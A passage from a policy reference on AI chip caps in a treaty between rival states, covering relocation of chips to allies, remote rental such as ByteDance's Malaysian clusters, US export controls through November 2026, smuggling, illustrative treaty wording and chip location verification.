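A could build faster links. Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical training run on 10 GW of power, split between 23 American sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Distance was a minor problem, since a signal would cross the whole route in about 24 milliseconds. But the model had 72 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. The network would still add less than 1 per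 cent to the cost of building the data centres and at most five days to a 100-day run. This estimate assumes cables laid along highways, so it applies much better to a neighbouring ally than to one across an ocean.

The alternative is for sites to communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites merge their changes. A Google team tested a version in which no site has to wait for the others (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way did about as well on standard tests as models trained the ordinary way.

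The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model at sites spread across the United States. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes as relatively achievable with existing connections. Ordinary training across the same sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large run would reserve better links. The tests show that the method works over ordinary links, but not how well it would work on models hundreds or thousands of times larger.

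Epoch AI's review of December 2025 found that going from one site to eight when training a model was equivalent to dividing the available computing power by 1.5. If A trained a single model on all 13 million chips at that loss, it would get the equivalent of about 8.7 million chips in one place, so it would do better to use only its 10 million at home. If the loss grows steadily each time the number of sites doubles, as the review's extrapolation assumes, the divisor for two sites would be about 1.14, and A would have the equivalent of 11.4 million chips.

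This calculation overstates the disadvantage of placing chips in C, because A would already have to train across many sites at home. The largest data centres in the review held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 per cent of A's cap. The loss may also shrink for larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of the implications for AI governance, cites evidence that distributed training methods become more effective as models grow and sometimes outperform ordinary training.

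A might not need to train across the border at all. Suppose it had been using 6 million chips for training and 4 million to run finished models for customers. It could move 3 million chips' worth of the customer work to C, which would leave 9 million chips at home for training, 50% more than before. AGSI calls this kind of customer work "migratory and price sensitive", and the main traffic across the border would be requests and answers.

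Some kinds of training are also easy to split between distant sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Distant chips can generate the attempts and send them home, where other chips update the model. Epoch AI describes one such run, INTELLECT-2, in which the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts used four times as much computing power as updating the model.

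The technical limits therefore affect which work A would send to C. They would protect B only if B's sole concern were very large single training runs and C were too far away for fast links.

### What the rival could see and do

B would probably notice 3 GW of new data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on a test in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all those below it. To stay under that size, A and C would have to spread 3 million chips over at least 300 sites. Even with 100,000 chips at each site, they would need 30 sites, and according to the paper, hiding just one facility that large would be difficult. Outsiders without spy satellites can follow construction too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a public database that uses commercial satellite images and building permits.

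Satellite images cannot show who is using the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Such records would help enforce a rule that counts chips by owner, but a rule that counts them by user requires records of computing jobs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that large providers notify the American government of the big data centres they own and of large cloud jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that they report the locations of their data centres to domestic regulators. If A adopted these rules, the reports would go to A, and B would have to trust what A passed on.

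The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give B some warning, because it would require each party to announce any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, at least 14 days in advance. B would then know where the chips had gone, though it might not know who was using them. But under a host rule, A could openly announce the shipment and point out that it still had only 10 million chips on its soil.

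B's simplest answer would be to do the same with an ally of its own. The two rivals would be equal again at 13 million chips each, but the treaty would no longer limit either of them. If B had no ally with enough electricity and access to chips, it could complain to A or leave the treaty. The threat to leave would deter A only if A valued the cap on B more than its own extra chips.

### A missile in Britain and a chip in C

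The Trident sale resembles the outright sale in the example. A missile sold to Britain left American command, and the United States could build another for itself. The sale increased the alliance's total but not the number of missiles the United States could fire. The Pershing II missiles in West Germany remained American property under American command. Chips that A sells to a company in C and leases back are abroad and foreign-owned, but A still uses them.

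The later Trident arrangement has a similar legal form, with the roles reversed. Britain leases the missiles it commands, just as A in the example leases the chips it computes on. In both cases the state leasing the equipment is the one using it, so legal ownership is a poor guide to who benefits.

A missile also has one commander at a time, and returning a British Trident to American command would require Britain's consent and a visible handover. But chips in C could work for C's companies during the day and A's at night, and an operator could change that split with software. Even chips sold outright to C could therefore add to A's capacity at short notice, if C agreed. B might count 3 million chips as C's when the treaty is signed, and A could be using them a month later.

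A's reasons would also be harder to judge. Unlike a Pershing II in West Germany, a chip gains no reach by moving to C, but C may have cheaper electricity or be closer to customers. A company might move chips there for those reasons even without a treaty, so B would struggle to prove from the move alone that A meant to evade the cap.

### Retained use and allied growth

B can complain of two harms. The first is retained use, where A can compute on more chips than its cap allows. The second is allied growth, where A's ally has more chips for its own purposes. Only the first occurs if A's companies keep all the chips in C for themselves, and only the second occurs if they sell them outright. A deal that gives C's companies 1 million of the 3 million chips and leaves A the rest causes both.

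| | Retained use by A | Growth of C's own holdings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer ban | Stops a sale with a lease back, but not the use of chips that A's companies still own | Stops sales by A, but not C's purchases from others |
| Ban on basing abroad | Stops A's companies from keeping their own chips in C, but not from leasing C's | No effect |
| Non-circumvention clause | Covers it in principle, if B can show that A has the use | Little or no effect |
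| User counting rule | Adds the chips to A's total | No effect |

The ABM Treaty banned both transfers and basing abroad. Together, these bans would cover all three versions of the example. But they would not stop A from renting chips that C had bought from somebody else, because A would not have transferred any chips or based any abroad.

A non-circumvention clause is better suited to a country that keeps using the chips it moves abroad than to growth in an ally's own capacity, but it works only if the treaty makes clear what the cap denies. Under a host rule, A could argue that the treaty limits only the chips on its soil and that it has not exceeded that limit by any route, much as the United States could argue over the Pershing II. Under a user rule, B could add the 3 million chips to A's total and point to an ordinary breach of the cap, without having to argue evasion.

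Allied growth is harder to describe as circumvention, because A's cap doesn't limit C. How much this matters depends on what B wanted from the treaty. If B was worried about what A's own companies might build, an outright sale does it little harm. If B thinks as Gromyko did about the weapons facing the Soviet Union, it will count every chip on the other side, and the total will be the same 13 million after a sale as after a lease.

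## What export controls show about computing through third countries

No treaty limits AI chips, so the example of states A and C is invented. The nearest real evidence comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have looked for such chips elsewhere. Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, had seen Chinese firms obtain restricted items through third countries. It responded by requiring licences for more destinations, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors* (2023).

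### Limits on relocation in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) lists 18 exempt allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea; about 120 countries whose imports the rule capped; and adversaries, including China and Russia, that could not buy the chips at all.

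The rule set its quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a measure on which an Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. A company with approval for one country could import up to about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027, also outside the quota. The quota therefore limited ordinary sales to a country but did not cap the total number of chips there.

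Large companies such as Microsoft and Google faced separate limits. With a "universal" approval, a company could build data centres across the middle group without seeking a licence each time. In return, it could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group. An American company also had to keep at least 50 per cent in the United States. If it had a million chips, it could have put up to 500,000 in Japan, an ally, but only 70,000 in Malaysia, which was in the middle group.

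The effect of these percentages on the invented case, in which A's companies had 10 million chips at home and 3 million in C, would have depended on which country C was. If A is the United States and approved companies own all 13 million chips, those in C are 23 per cent of the total. If C were Malaysia, the move would break the 7 per cent limit, though the companies could spread the same 3 million chips over four such countries. If C were Japan, the rule would allow it. The limits were also shares of a total that could grow, so a company that bought more chips for its American sites could place more abroad. BIS wanted to keep most advanced computing in friendly hands and had no reason to limit what the United States and its allies held together, so the rule was loosest for allied countries, where a rival worried about allies would most want limits.

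The exemption for allies depended on who owned and used the chips as well as where they were located. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the buyer had to be in an allied country, and both the buyer and its parent had to have their headquarters in one. The buyer also had to certify that it would not rent the chips to customers from outside the allied countries for training the most powerful closed models. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, describes the rule as a ban on leasing restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers, but the certificate covered only the training of models above a computing threshold.

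Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Nobody therefore knows how well the percentages would have worked.

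### Renting a chip instead of buying it

When Nvidia ships a chip to a Malaysian company, it exports the chip. If a Chinese company then rents that chip remotely, only data and programs cross the border. In January, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) explained that BIS did not regard cloud computing services as exports, and that providers had relied on this for nearly twenty years. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained that China could get round the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy" (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

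Chinese companies used this gap heavily. Citing the Financial Times, Jacobs reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia on chips leased from non-Chinese operators. The newspaper's sources said the shift began in April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

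ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud is the best documented. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported plans for a Malaysian cluster of about 36,000 B200s, Nvidia Blackwell chips that the United States does not allow into China. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that investors including a Singapore venture-capital firm set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company. Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. Aolani said its customers did not own the chips or have any claim over them.

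The new cluster would cost about $2.5 billion, while Aolani operated about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. It was not clear who was paying for the expansion, according to *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* in Tom's Hardware. If ByteDance was paying, Aolani's ownership of the cluster would mean little in practice.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a deal worth up to $100 million. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, also citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the purchase went ahead only after the Indonesian operator found its Chinese customer.

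| User | Host state | Chips | Owner | Stage reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Singapore and Malaysia | Number not reported | Non-Chinese operators | In use in 2025 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300, in GB200 racks | Indonesian operator | Access obtained by autumn 2025 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Aolani Cloud | Planned in March 2026, with first payments reportedly made |
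| ByteDance | Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200s | Not reported | Under consideration in March 2026 |

Most of these details come from unnamed sources, and the two largest numbers are planned amounts. Under a treaty, only a rule that assigned chips to the user's country would count these chips as China's. A rule that assigned them to the owner's country would also let the parties argue over whether Aolani's home was Malaysia, Singapore or the Cayman Islands.

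### Whether the rentals were lawful

In March 2026 the export rules seemed to allow such clouds. Nvidia said the rules did so "by design". Chips bound for Malaysia did not usually need a licence, and ByteDance was not on the main American blacklists.

BIS has since made the answer less clear. On 31 May it confirmed that a November 2023 licence requirement still applied to advanced chips destined for any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it was. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters had wondered whether this requirement had lapsed with the Diffusion Rule. The guidance plainly covered a sale to ByteDance's own subsidiary in Malaysia, but it did not clearly cover one to Aolani.

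In November BIS went further, claiming that the older requirement, which applied to exports "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, had always covered chips in a data centre where such a company used more than half of the computing power remotely. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. On this reading, Aolani would have needed a licence if ByteDance was to be its main customer. The Indonesian operator's purchase may have needed one too, because the operator already had a Chinese customer in mind.

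The companies still had good reason to think they were acting legally. BIS had long treated cloud services as something other than exports, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it. The dispute resembles the one over Article XII of SALT II, because in both cases one side later read a broad phrase to cover conduct it disliked. But unlike Moscow, which could only complain, BIS can enforce its reading with penalties, subject to the courts.

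### The rule of November 2026 and the bills in Congress

A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of the gap without classifying rental as an export. Its stated purpose is to ensure that existing controls "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). BIS set out what it meant by "circumvented", a verb that SALT II used without defining.

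A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, and linked data centres count together. If an operator starts serving such a customer after delivery, it must ask BIS for authorisation itself. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Even if its B200s were no more powerful than H100s, ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be 48 times the threshold.

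The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees. So ByteDance might be able to keep running TikTok's recommendations on rented chips, but not to train a language model on them.

BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Holland & Knight add that chips going to the United Arab Emirates, one of the Gulf states hosting large American-backed campuses, need a licence unless the company is approved. The same rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its approvals for data centre companies. As of December 2026, American controls restrict what Chinese companies can use abroad but set no percentage limit on what American companies can place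 there.

Congress may give the restrictions a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access directly, issue licences for it and punish violations. The bill was still pending in the Senate in November, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The milder Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican John Moolenaar introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily.

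The AI Overwatch Act has moved furthest. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms. Eastland describes a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whereas *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on both sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. A companion bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips.

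### Chips that smugglers brought into China

With relocation, a Chinese company rents a chip that stays in Malaysia. Smuggling instead moves the chip to China, but the chip may still appear in Malaysian records, so a host rule could keep counting it toward Malaysia's total.

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are rough. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. More recent figures are mostly in dollars. In May 2026 the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Those minimums add up to $800 million, which would buy about 11,500 B200s at the price of ByteDance's planned cluster (about $70,000 per chip, including its share of the server).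 The true total for these networks could be much higher.

The largest sum concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, connects it to nearly $12 billion of Nvidia orders, enough for about 170,000 B200s at the same price. Some or all of the chips may have stayed in data centres outside China, so this figure is not an estimate of smuggling. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put it and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist.

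Culper Research, an investment firm that bets against companies' shares, estimated that more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its previous financial year was linked to China. Culper stood to profit from a high figure, and such revenue can include lawful sales and rentals as well as smuggling.

Host states can act against smuggling. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports that Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for shipments of high-performance American chips, including those in transit. The permits apply to chips leaving the country, so they would not have affected ByteDance's rentals.

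### How far the evidence applies to a cap

The timing of these moves suggests that companies move their computing to places with looser rules. Chinese companies shifted training abroad after Washington tightened the controls on the H20. In November 2026, when a scandal at Nvidia made new restrictions likely, some of them tried to reserve capacity overseas before the rules changed.

Chinese companies also had other reasons to use foreign data centres. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has large AI teams in Singapore and the United States, so it would need some data centres abroad anyway. But training can take place far from customers, so the lack of advanced chips at home better explains why Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models abroad.

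Data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers also reacted quickly to the new rule by offering their capacity to American buyers, the head of Liquid Compute, a start-up that tracks rental prices, told Bloomberg. The hourly price of a B300, a more recent Nvidia chip, fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* also reports that the price had already been falling in October, so the later drop is weak evidence of the rule's effect. Liquid Compute is building an exchange for computing capacity, so it has a commercial interest in the story.

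China never agreed to the American restrictions, so its government had no reason to stop ByteDance's rentals, even though they frustrated American policy. Under a treaty cap, each government would have promised to respect the limit and could order its own companies to comply. This should reduce evasion by companies acting against their government's wishes, but it would not help if the government itself wanted the extra computing power.

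The United States could also rewrite its rules alone. Even so, more than four years passed between the first controls and a general rule on renting computing power abroad. Treaty parties would have to agree on any amendment, and the state that gained from a gap could refuse.

The November rule works because the United States has great influence over the supply of advanced chips. An operator in Malaysia that defies BIS may lose access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. China has no comparable influence over American companies. If a treaty capped both countries and American companies put extra chips in Japan, Beijing could not stop the deliveries by refusing a licence. The quick response of Asian data centres to an American rule is therefore poor evidence that a cap on the United States would be as easy to protect from circumvention.

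The hosts are different too. Malaysia is not a military ally of China, and its operators rent chips to Chinese companies. Analysts cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect American companies to take a larger share of Malaysian capacity as operators with Chinese customers struggle. A commercial host can replace one foreign customer with another, but a treaty ally such as Britain or Japan has security reasons to keep hosting American chips and would be less likely to give way if China objected.

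## What a clause on chip relocation would have to cover

Neither party could amend a treaty cap alone, and China would have little control over American chips in Japan outside the treaty. The drafters would therefore have to find the gaps in a relocation clause before the parties signed it.

### Published drafts on transfers to outsiders

The most detailed transfer rules are in the November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and colleagues would have a technical body approve and track every sale or transfer of AI chips. It would normally approve sales to other parties and refuse sales to states and companies outside the agreement. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between two parties, would also need the consent of an executive council, initially the United States and China. The equipment rule is stricter because chips last only a few years, while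 a state could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Parties would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the agreement on outsiders, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), but they would not have to enforce it themselves. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect outsiders, in reply to the objection that they would simply carry on.

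The draft would still let a company from an outside state rent chips in a member state and use them over a network, although inspectors would watch for forbidden training. The notes to the draft mention a ban on such access as a possible addition. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements. It finds that seven include registers of chip locations and three include export controls on AI chips, but it lists limits on outsiders' cloud access only for MIRI's draft.

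Two other proposals cover relocation less fully. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would limit the computing power used to develop any one AI system. The draft bans the transfer of systems above the limit and requires parties to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware, but it has no article on sending chips to states outside the treaty. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would allow large exports of the best chips only to states that comply with agreed safeguards. One aim is to prevent "compute havens", states that attract AI developers by not regulating them.

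All these proposals are meant to stop dangerous training everywhere, so it makes little difference which party holds the chips. If Japan joined MIRI's agreement, the same training limits would apply to American chips there as at home. Drafters of a national cap could borrow the tracking and notice rules, but they would need to add a rule for which country's total each chip counts toward.

### Items and acts

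The ABM Treaty's ban extended to components and blueprints, because an ally with both could build the system itself. A clause on chips would need to be similarly broad. If it covered only loose chips, a company could ship them inside servers. If it left out memory, a company could send processors and memory separately for an ally to assemble. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any group of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is the combined memory of 16 H100s. Without the memory limit, someone could avoid monitoring by using slower chips with a great deal of memory.

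The parties would also need a list of chips. American law has one, which the Chip Security Act uses by referring to export classes 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But the United States can change that list alone. A treaty list should require both sides' consent and include a quick way to add new models, since a chip wouldn't count towards either side's total until it was listed. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body make some urgent changes for 30 days while the council decides, and new chips could be added the same way.

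Equipment and designs are harder to cover. If both parties had to approve every sale, as in MIRI's draft, Beijing could veto sales of American tools to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced processors and memory. Washington would not sign such a treaty, and a duty to give notice of sales is probably the most that two rivals could agree on. Without notice, one side could help an ally build a chip industry, and the other might not learn of it until the chips appeared.

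The Washington Naval Treaty's "gift, sale or any mode of transfer" is a good model for the acts of handing over chips, and the ABM Treaty's ban on deployment abroad covers equipment that its owner keeps. The missile treaties have no rule on remote access, because missiles could not be rented by the hour, and they have little on financing. An American company could lend a Japanese operator the price of 100,000 chips and take computing time instead of interest. It could also pay the operator to keep chips ready for a crisis, and records of use would not show this arrangement until the crisis came. The clause therefore has to count a right to use chips as well as actual use.

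New production needs its own rule. Chips that an American company orders from Taiwan for a site in Japan may never enter the United States, so a limit on exports from American territory would not cover them. The clause should apply to the companies that sell or order the chips, wherever the factory is, much as the Naval Treaty's limits applied to ships built for foreign navies. Under MIRI's draft, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory until a company installs it in a declared data centre.

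### Companies, recipients and the test for a breach

The missile treaties could address governments alone because governments owned the missiles. Companies own most AI chips, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model. Scher and colleagues note that the United States carried out that treaty through a 1998 statute and Commerce Department rules that bound American firms.

The clause should cover any company with an American parent, because a clause limited to companies based in the United States would leave out their subsidiaries in Singapore. Even then, a company could move its legal seat to an ally and remove all the chips it keeps abroad from the American total without moving any of them. The clause could keep counting such a company's chips toward the American total for five years after the move, by which time most of the chips it had at the start would be out of date.

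Sales between the two capped parties need little attention, because the chips move from one total to the other. The clause should concentrate on recipients outside the treaty, including companies and international organisations as well as governments. Otherwise, a company could sell to a private broker who then supplied an allied ministry.

A test of purpose would be too easy to pass. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that demand for computing is growing so fast that it is "neither practical nor expedient" to keep AI infrastructure only in the United States. An American company could give that reason for almost any data centre abroad, and it would often be true. But a ban on anything that might weaken the cap would be too broad, since it could forbid training Japanese engineers.

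The clause would probably work best if it tested for one defined result, whether a party has access to more computing power than its limit allows. MIRI's draft comes close to this in its rule on small groups of chips. Parties may not split up or reassign chips to evade the duty to declare them, or to bring a group below the size that must be declared. An inspector could check a group's size without asking about motives.

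### Existing hosting contracts

American companies already have chips in allied countries, and a treaty that made no provision for their contracts would likely cause a dispute as soon as it took effect. START I exempted existing patterns of cooperation but set no limit on quantity. A chip treaty would need a limit, so the parties should list each contract with its site, capacity and end date. The listed chips would be exempt only from notice and inspection. They would still count towards the American total, and the cap would have to be high enough to include them.

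Replacements should stay within the listed capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. If companies could replace chips one for one, a site with 10,000 H100s could install 10,000 chips 2.5 times as powerful and grow to 25,000 H100-equivalents without a new contract. The list should also use a cutoff date before the talks became public, because companies would otherwise hurry to sign contracts during the negotiations.

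### Illustrative wording

The wording below is this reference's own illustration. It comes from no government or published draft, and the numbers are placeholders.

1. **Items.** "Covered chips" are the AI chips listed in Annex 1, alone or in servers, measured in H100-equivalents. "Related items" are high-bandwidth memory, chip-making equipment, and designs for covered chips.
2. **Persons.** Each Party answers for its government, for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent on its territory, and for companies that these control. If a company moves its headquarters abroad, the Party answers for it for five more years.
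3. **Counting.** A Party's total includes every covered chip on its territory. It also includes every covered chip elsewhere that the Party or its persons own, lease, use by remote access or have a right to use. It leaves out capacity abroad that persons of third states have reserved for their own work for at least a year. The user of a chip is whoever chooses what it runs.
4. **Transfers.** Each Party gives 60 days' notice before its persons send, sell, lease or give more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in a year to any site or group of related recipients in a third state, wherever the factory is. Delivery waits until the host state accepts the records and inspections in Annex 2. Each Party also gives notice before its persons supply related items or help a third state to make covered chips.
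5. **Circumvention.** Neither Party obtains, through any third state, organisation or company, the use of more computing power than its limit allows, whatever its reason.
6. **Existing contracts.** Paragraph 4 does not apply to the contracts in Annex 3, or to replacements within the capacity and dates listed there.
7. **Remedy.** If inspectors find that a Party exceeds its limit through chips abroad, it switches off the same capacity at home within 30 days. If it does not, the other Party may raise its own limit by the excess for as long as the excess lasts.

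The counting rule covers most arrangements. It combines the host, owner and user rules, so a company can't escape it by changing only who owns the chips or where they are. It doesn't mention financing, because a lender that takes computing time as payment has a right to use the chips and so already falls under the user rule. The paragraph on circumvention covers arrangements the drafters did not foresee, such as an allied laboratory that ran American jobs as a "research partner".

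### Five cases

The table applies this wording to five cases. The quantities are invented except the last, which is the size of the cluster ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia.

| Case | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Added to a capped total | Notice of delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An American cloud company's data centre in Japan | 100,000 | 70,000, to the American total | Yes |
| An American sale to Japan's government for its own research | 200,000 | None | Yes |
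| An American sale to a Japanese company, with a lease back | 300,000 | 300,000, to the American total | Yes |
| A purchase by British hospitals for their own use | 5,000 | None | No |
| A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia | At least 36,000 | All of them, to the Chinese total | Yes, by the United States if an American company sells the chips |

Suppose that 50,000 chips in the cloud company's data centre run the company's own AI services, American customers rent another 20,000, and Japanese firms have reserved another 30,000 for three years. Only the chips reserved by Japanese firms would stay off the American total. The chips running the company's own services would count even if people in Japan were using its chatbot, because the company decides what those chips run, and moving this work to Japan would free its chips in America for training. Chips rented by the hour to Japanese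 firms would also count under the one-year rule, because the company could take them back at any time. Cloud companies would certainly fight such a strict rule.

The sale to Japan's government shows a limit of the clause. Suppose Japanese researchers train a model on the 200,000 chips and then give the United States a copy. If the United States had ordered the work, China could complain of circumvention. But if Japan trained the model for its own reasons and shared it afterwards, the United States would have gained something valuable without using any of the chips in Japan. A cap on chips can't prevent this, and a ban on sharing models between allies would need a separate treaty.

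The sale with a lease back is the easiest of the five, because the American seller keeps a right to use all 300,000 chips.

The British hospitals could buy their chips without anyone notifying China. If they rented out spare capacity at night to an American company, that share would count toward the American total. The notification threshold of 10,000 chips is about the size at which satellites can reliably spot a data centre. A lower threshold would produce many notices about purchases that hardly matter, while a higher one would make it easier to build up a large stock through unreported purchases.

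The Chinese company's rental would be lawful as long as China had room under its cap. American export controls, by contrast, are meant to keep such chips from Chinese companies altogether. The illustrative wording does not require the United States to lift those controls, but China would probably ask why it should count chips in Malaysia that the United States was also trying to take away.

### Verification on a host state's soil

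Under MIRI's draft, each party would have 120 days to file a register of its larger groups of chips, listing their location, type, number and serial numbers, and would have to update it every 90 days. If the treaty were between two rivals, Japan would not be a party and would file nothing. American companies could still declare the chips they own or use there, and those declarations could be checked against the sellers' records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last company recorded as holding it would be responsible.

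Public information is a poor substitute for such a register. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI had traced only about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips to specific buildings, though it had looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, had no known owner.

Inspectors would need the host's consent, and there are good precedents for getting it. In December 1987, the five NATO countries that had agreed to host American missiles covered by the INF Treaty agreed to let Soviet inspectors visit the bases. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Under the illustrative wording, the host would have to consent before delivery, because it would have much less reason to agree once it had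 the chips.

The draft's rules for challenge inspections would suit a cap less well. A party would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the council agreed by consensus. Since the United States and China would be the council's only members at first, each could block inspections of its own companies' sites. Under a cap, either side should be able to order a limited number of inspections without the other's consent.

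Chips could also help to prove where they are. In a delay-based check, a trusted server sends a coded challenge to the chip and times the answer. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Someone trying to hide a chip's location could delay the answer but couldn't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel.

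The method works in demonstrations but has had little large-scale use. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have shown it on Nvidia H100s. Nvidia has developed its own location software, and Reuters, citing two people who knew Google's operations, reported that Google already tracks its in-house chips. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, takes the H100 prototypes as proof that the technology is ready, while trade associations for the chip and technology industries say that it is untested and needs years of review. The associations have a commercial interest in delay, but no rival government has yet had a strong reason to try to defeat the system.

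The weakest point is the secret key a chip uses to sign its answer. Anyone who copied it could have another device near the server answer in the chip's place. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip itself, which should make it harder to copy. Even a perfect system would locate a chip only roughly, though usually well enough to identify the country, and would not show what the customer was doing.

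For a relocation clause, that last limit matters most. A location check can reveal that a smuggler moved a chip from Malaysia to China. But when an American company uses chips in Japan, the dispute is over who uses the chips, not where they are. Inspectors would have to see contracts and records of computing jobs, and might rerun some jobs to test the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering and verification that protects users' secrets do not yet exist "at governance grade". Scher and colleagues think it might take another two to five years to develop chip security good enough for confident remote monitoring. A treaty signed before then would need people on site.

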